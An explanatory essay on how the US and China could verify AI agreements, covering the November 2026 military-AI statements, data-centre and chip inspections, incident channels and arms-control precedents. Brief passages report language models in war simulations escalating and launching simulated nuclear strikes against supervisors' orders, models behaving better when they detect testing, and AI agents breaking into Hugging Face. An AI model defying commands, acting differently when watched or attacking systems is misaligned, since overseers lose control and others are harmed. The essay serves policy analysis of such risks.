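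Deployment commitments are hard to check on a drone. It may carry its own chip so that it can keep working when the enemy jams its radio, which leaves no central record of its decisions. An inspector who examined its software could learn how it recognises targets, and so how to fool it. A technician could also load different software as soon as the inspector left. Inspectors could count drones, as the Florence inspectors count tanks, but a count would not show when a drone may fire without human approval.

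### The November 2026 statements on military AI

Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the next day that the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. Bessent added that competition between the two countries would not affect the agreement.

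China's official account, Xinhua's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), is broader and vaguer. It reports Xi as saying that the two countries should communicate more, guard against the risks of AI and ensure that AI always stays under human control. It does not mention military use. Xi may still have agreed to what Bessent described, since such accounts leave out much of what leaders discuss. But a Chinese official accused of breaking the military promise could point out that China's account contains no such promise.

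The presidents did not agree about regulation. Trump warned that it could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

At a summit in Lima in November 2024, Xi and President Biden made an earlier, narrower promise that humans, not AI, would make any decision to use nuclear weapons, as GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* reported. The United States had already barred AI from bypassing its nuclear launch procedures, but China had resisted making a public declaration. Using a nuclear weapon is at least a recognisable event. Bessent's version covers far more and is less precise, because he spoke at one point of "any military decisions" and at another only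 of "major" military actions.

"Involved" is vague too. If a system proposes 1,000 targets in an hour and one officer has to approve each of them, the officer has an average of 3.6 seconds per target. A human is involved in every decision but probably has little control over any of them.

Human judgement can also depend on AI before the final decision. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes a Pentagon strategy for linking its forces, in which AI sorts incoming information to speed up commanders' decisions. The strategy also aims to include nuclear command and communications. A commander could make the final choice while seeing only the information the software selected.

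Some evidence could still help check the promise. Each government could publish the orders that say which decisions need a person's approval, and at what rank. Foreign officers could watch an exercise and see whether crews waited for that approval. Approval logs could show how long officers took over each decision, and many three-second approvals would suggest that officers were barely reviewing the decisions. Defectors and intercepted messages might reveal secret orders to let the machines act alone.

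Most of this evidence would come from peacetime, when it is easiest to keep a human in charge. An army could use human approval in exercises and switch it off in a war, after the foreign observers had left. This might only require changing one software setting. Inspectors could not see whether an officer had really considered a recommendation, and an army is unlikely to open its wartime command system to its enemy.

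Both governments have a reason to keep the promise even without inspectors, since neither wants a software fault to start a war. This incentive is strongest for nuclear weapons and weaker for tasks such as shooting down incoming missiles, where waiting for a person to decide could mean losing a ship.

### What could be checked instead

Since inspectors can't see the most important military decisions, the two countries might exchange procedures first. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* suggests that it may be too early for AI arms control and points to confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation instead of agreed limits. Washington and Beijing could each describe how their forces test AI systems and who can authorise their use. Either could lie, but the other could compare the written description with its own intelligence.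 Writing the descriptions would also force both governments to decide what "involved" means.

Rules of conduct with a regular review of incidents would suit drones and other mobile weapons better than inspection. Each side would record dangerous behaviour that its crews had seen and raise it in private, as the Cold War navies did. The rules would have to cover visible acts, such as how close an unmanned boat may come to a warship, because the warship's crew cannot tell whether a person or a program was steering. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two countries agreed to do so in September 2026. The channel could host such reviews if both sides sent people who knew about military operations.

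Joint testing would address a different worry, that a model might behave dangerously even when its owner wants it to be safe. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes two sets of simulations in which language models played military or political decision-makers. In a 2024 study, all five models tended to escalate conflicts, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear options. In a 2025 study of 12 newer models, some launched simulated nuclear strikes in defiance of their supervisor's commands, and better reasoning did not solve the problem.

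Those models are now old, and simulations may not show how a model would behave in a real war. But American and Chinese researchers could run the same scenarios on their own models and compare the results without handing over any weights. They would learn something about shared dangers, but not whether either army was using the model they had tested. A model may also behave better when it can tell that it is being tested. Researchers who study a model's inner workings cannot yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept as conclusive.

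Inspecting a few declared data centres would give the strongest evidence, but only about those sites. It is best suited to public AI services. If a state fears that terrorists will get help from a rival's poorly safeguarded product, checking the data centres that serve the product would address much of the danger, as long as the company has not published the weights. Inspection would do little to reassure a state worried about the rival's army, which can run its own copy elsewhere.

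The two countries could start by testing the verification system at one commercial data centre each, using an old model that neither would mind losing. Engineers could then try to cheat the system and steal from it before either government trusted it with a frontier model.

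## Would the United States and China accept inspectors?

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. As of early December 2026, they have not agreed to any inspection of chips, data centres or models.

### What the two governments have agreed

At a summit in May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold government talks on AI. The first talks took place in September during trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The United States proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security. Bessent told CNBC that he wanted the two countries to agree on the main risks, including AI agents that escape control and hackers who don't work for a government (now財經's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*).

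Xi visited Washington later that week, and both governments then announced a dialogue and "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts. The White House described a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI". China's State Council used almost the same words but called the technology AI. The White House said the next exchange would occur "by November 2026", and China said "in November 2026".

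The White House did not define an incident for the US-China incident channel, as Stan (2026) noted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. In mid-November it was still unclear who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*.

It is also unclear whether the November exchange took place. On 10 November Bessent said the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI's risks, but it does not mention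 a session of the dialogue. Five days later, an article by Gilad Abiri in the Chinese outlet Caixin still described the next exchange as due in November. Neither government appears to have reported a session by early December. The leaders' understanding in Shenzhen about keeping humans involved in military decisions does not provide for inspectors either.

The Trump administration has also set a limit on the talks. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reported. An administration that distrusts international control of AI is unlikely to welcome foreign officials in American data centres, even though the missile treaties showed that two countries can inspect each other without creating a global authority.

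### The case for inspection

A country or AI developer that slows down alone may fall behind. When an interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance whether the United States would pause AI development if the risks became intolerable, he said he did not know, because China might not pause too, according to AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*. In July 2026, AI developers called for tools to "pace the frontier", which means to control how fast the most capable models advance.

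Inspection is meant to remove that fear without requiring the two governments to be friends. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes a pact with shared warning signs and brakes that both sides could enforce. Each government would still suspect the other, but it would have enough evidence of the other's restraint to risk restraining itself.

Engineers cannot build the right tools until somebody decides what to check. Amodo, the firm that tested monitoring equipment on a rack of chips, lists several possible claims, including that a data centre is serving a particular model that has passed certain tests, or that a training run is using only agreed code and data. Some tools can check several claims but others work for only one, so Amodo has asked companies and governments which claims matter most.

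American, Chinese and other researchers worked together on *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper for the Safe AI Forum (Shih, Song et al., 2026). They draw on past cooperation to explore what the two countries could verify and how to turn broad goals into claims that someone can check. For example, the goal "AI must stay safe" could become the claim "this site serves only models on the approved list". They discuss oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. A visiting auditor is a form of oversight, a hash that identifies a model is a form of proof, and a network tap is part of a data centre's infrastructure.

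Shih and colleagues treat the three approaches as complementary, which makes sense because each has gaps that another can fill. For example, an auditor can ask why a cable leaves the building, which no one could learn from a hash. Shih and colleagues also acknowledge that the methods are at different stages of development and need more testing with governments and companies. The paper shows that researchers from both countries can agree on a list of options, but it does not commit either government to any of them.

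### Inspectors both countries already admit

The United States and China already let foreign inspectors into private businesses. Both belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which international inspectors visit commercial chemical plants to check that they are not making weapons. If the owner of an American plant refuses, the government can ask a court for a warrant. Private ownership of data centres therefore complicates inspection legally but does not rule it out.

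The convention also shows the limits of this willingness. It allows challenge inspections, but the American law that implements it lets the president refuse one that might threaten national security. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

A closer precedent comes from accounting. For years China stopped American regulators from examining the auditors of Chinese companies listed in New York, citing state secrecy. In 2020 Congress passed a law that threatened to remove those companies from American stock exchanges. The two sides reached an agreement in August 2022. That autumn more than 30 staff of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the American regulator, spent about nine weeks in Hong Kong inspecting auditors' files and interviewing their employees. The board announced in December that it had obtained complete access for the first time.

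China accepted those inspectors because its companies would otherwise have lost access to American investors. Audit files are much less sensitive than a frontier model, and the inspectors worked in Hong Kong, not on the mainland. Still, the case is evidence against the idea that Beijing will never let American officials check Chinese companies. It also suggests that a government may drop an objection about secrets when the consequences of maintaining it are serious enough.

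### Reasons to refuse

American officials already accuse Chinese companies of stealing AI technology, so they would worry about espionage. An inspector might copy a model's weights, or study the guards and cabling for a later break-in. Supporters of inspection can answer that someone counting chips does not need access to the weights, and that the host can search and escort visitors. This answer is less convincing for checks on which model is running than for a chip count, because the inspectors' equipment then has to handle data from the model.

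A state with a lead has another reason to refuse. An article in War on the Rocks considers a deal in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance. Such warnings could benefit both under three conditions:

- both expect AI development to continue
- neither expects a small, temporary lead to become a lasting monopoly
- a sudden emergency effort to catch up would cost more than secrecy would gain

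If a large lead could instead become permanent, the leader would have a strong incentive to hide its progress. The two governments do not seem to have decided which of these situations they are in. Bessent said after the Shenzhen summit that American labs must stay ahead because this is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models (AsiaOne). In September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

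China has the opposite worry. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that Beijing will not sign an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place. Salib wants Washington to be ready to threaten to throttle trade so that China has a reason to accept limits on both countries. A threat worked in the accounting case, which gives this some support, but it worked because Chinese companies wanted American investors. Bessent said China was ordering few of the Nvidia H200 chips it could buy under licence because it was trying to build its own supply. If that continues, threats to restrict chip sales will be less effective.

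Even if both governments accepted inspectors, private companies would have secrets to protect. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in the year to stress-test each other's public models. Both are American companies under the same laws, and customers could already use the models, so inspectors from a rival state would be much harder for them to accept. Some Chinese developers have less to lose because they publish their models' weights, but they would still want to hide their training methods and data.

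Sceptics also point out that a government could open a commercial data centre to inspectors and train a better model in a secret one. Harack and colleagues describe this as an asymmetric burden of proof. Inspectors could disprove a promise by finding one hidden site, but could not prove that none exist, however many clean visits they made. Methods for finding hidden sites work best against large projects, so the objection is strong if the agreement covers small training runs and weaker if it covers only the largest.

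American chip controls create a difficulty that the missile treaties did not have, because neither side in those treaties was trying to stop the other from buying parts. The United States restricts which chips China may buy, and in November it tightened the rules again, including for overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. A Chinese list of chips would show Washington how well these controls were working. Serial numbers could expose smugglers, and the number of Chinese-made chips would reveal how far the domestic industry had progressed. Washington might press harder if the list showed weakness, or look for new restrictions if it showed strength. China would be in the position of the British minister, described by Coe and Vaynman, who feared showing the "bareness of the cupboard".

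Washington could promise not to use the list to enforce export rules, but Beijing could not check that promise. A more believable offer would be to license more chips for sites that accept monitoring, so that China gained something each time it declared a site. That would weaken the export controls, which many American officials consider their best tool. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the dispute over chips was still unresolved after the Shenzhen summit.

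### Alerts and parallel safety work

*Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) quotes experts who think the two countries should leave arms control aside for now, and who see more room for cooperation on crisis management and shared weaknesses in cybersecurity. An alert requires a government to reveal one event, and the government can decide case by case whether to send one.

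Alerts address a real danger. A group of American and Chinese security experts has warned that an AI system could interfere with a nuclear command network or start a military cyber operation. Officials might then have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked (AsiaOne, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, 2026). Data-centre inspectors could not help in that time, but a call from the other capital might.

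The two countries could also do safety work in parallel. Each would test its own companies' models, using methods that both had discussed, without letting in the other's officials. Abiri proposes that the dialogue next address what developers must do before they release a system. Both governments have reasons to want careful testing, since a model that helps a terrorist or damages a bank's computers is a problem at home as well as abroad. Parallel work suits these shared dangers, but it does less to reassure a government that fears its rival is using the time to get ahead.

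Supporters of inspection would reply that an alert comes after something has gone wrong, and only if the government responsible chooses to send it. That government could also call a deliberate attack an accident. Without logs or access to the system involved, the other government would have little evidence to judge the claim. This is a good reason to add evidence to the channel later, but opening it need not wait for full inspection.

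The two approaches may develop together. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* expects a process of at least one to two years to produce several layers of cooperation, including technical exchanges on testing under political supervision, rather than a single arms-control treaty. It also identifies an obstacle in China, where ministries, security agencies, the armed forces and new technical bodies all have a stake in AI, but none clearly has the authority to evaluate the risks of frontier models. Even if both leaders supported an inspection agreement, it would need someone in Beijing who could approve the equipment and take responsibility for the results.

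### Three inspections or seven

Even if both governments accepted inspection in principle, they could still fail to agree on how much. In December 1962 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered President Kennedy two or three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests. Inspectors would have visited the sites of unexplained seismic tremors, which might have been earthquakes or underground explosions. Khrushchev believed an American negotiator had indicated that this number would be enough. Washington had been asking for eight to ten and came down to seven early in 1963, but the Soviet side would not go above three.

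Suppose a country had 50 unexplained tremors in a year and five of them were secret tests. If inspectors visited three sites at random, they would have about a 28 per cent chance of choosing at least one of the tests. With seven visits, the chance would be about 55 per cent. Real inspectors would have picked the most suspicious tremors instead of choosing at random, but they might also have reached the right place and found nothing. Seven visits were better than three, but this calculation cannot establish whether either number was enough.

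In her 1999 book on the test-ban negotiations, *The Politics of Verification*, the political scientist Nancy Gallagher argued that deciding what counts as "adequate" verification is a political decision. Scientists can estimate how likely inspectors are to catch a given violation, but governments have to decide how much risk to accept. Their decision depends on how much they want the agreement and whether they can win over opponents at home. People who dislike an agreement can demand more inspection than the other side will ever allow, while those who want it badly may settle for too little.

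This applies to AI, where every proposed method has a known gap. An official who thinks a training limit would prevent a catastrophe might accept a system that could miss a training run on 1,000 chips, while one who thinks the limit would give China the lead would reject the same system as unverifiable. Better equipment would reduce their disagreement about the system, but they would still disagree about whether the limit is desirable.

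In the summer of 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union gave up on inspectors and banned only the tests that each could detect from outside. The treaty ended their tests in the atmosphere, but they then carried out more than a thousand underground. Washington and Beijing could similarly limit something that satellites can see, such as the number of very large data centres. Developers would have the same incentive to work around the limit, by spreading their training over smaller sites.

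### Possible first steps

Three modest steps would let the two governments learn something before they decided how much verification was enough.

| Step | What each side would reveal | What each side would learn | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel with regular reviews | Some of its accidents and how it responded | Whether the other side admits mistakes and corrects them | Incidents that nobody reports |
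| Joint test of equipment at a neutral site | Some of its methods for defeating monitors | Whether the equipment resists those methods | Methods that either side keeps back |
| Trial count at one commercial data centre each | The layout, chips and suppliers of one building | Whether the records match the chips, and how long a count takes | Chips everywhere else |

The incident channel is the easiest because both governments have already agreed to create it. They would first have to define an incident. The July break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform, is a useful test case. If American AI agents attacked a Chinese company in the same way, Washington could quickly name the model involved, say that the government had not ordered the attack and explain how the developer was stopping it. Beijing could then check whether the attack stopped. At a later review, American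 officials could bring logs and describe what the developer had changed, much as the Cold War navies discussed photographs of near-collisions.

A channel only helps if people are used to answering it. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy make this point in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026), whose full title says that Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking". China has repeatedly broken off maritime military talks during political disputes. The AI dialogue began as part of trade negotiations, so a tariff dispute could interrupt it too. The two governments could reduce this risk by giving the channel its own staff and promising to keep it open when other talks stop.

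A joint test of equipment would require more technical openness, but neither country would have to admit inspectors. Teams from the two countries could meet in a third country and use H200 chips, which China can already buy under licence, so the test would not give Chinese engineers access to restricted hardware. One team would run an ordinary declared job every day and, on days chosen by a coin toss, hide a small training run in that work. The other team would use the equipment to identify those days. In a 20-day test, a team that only guessed would have about a one-in-a-million chance of being right every day. The teams would then swap roles.

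Such a test would resemble the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. But intelligence agencies would have good reason to keep their best methods of attack secret, since they might want to use them later. A failure would clearly show that a device was unfit, but a device could pass and might still be vulnerable to an attack that one side had chosen not to try.

The trial count would be the first real inspection. Each government would find a company willing to take part and give the other side a list of the chips in one building. Inspectors would check a random sample of about 300 chips. If a pair of inspectors needed five minutes to find each chip and read its serial number, four pairs could finish in a little over six hours. China could choose a site with only licensed or Chinese-made chips to avoid revealing smuggled ones. An American company would probably want to remove customers' data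 from the machines first, and might expect the government to pay for the lost time.

Because each host would choose its own site, a trial count would not reveal hidden data centres. It would help find practical problems, such as how to count a chip away for repair, while the stakes were low. It would also provide precedents for expanding the limited system that Baker recommends starting with. The two governments would have to agree beforehand not to treat a discrepancy as proof of cheating, or companies would have good reason not to volunteer.
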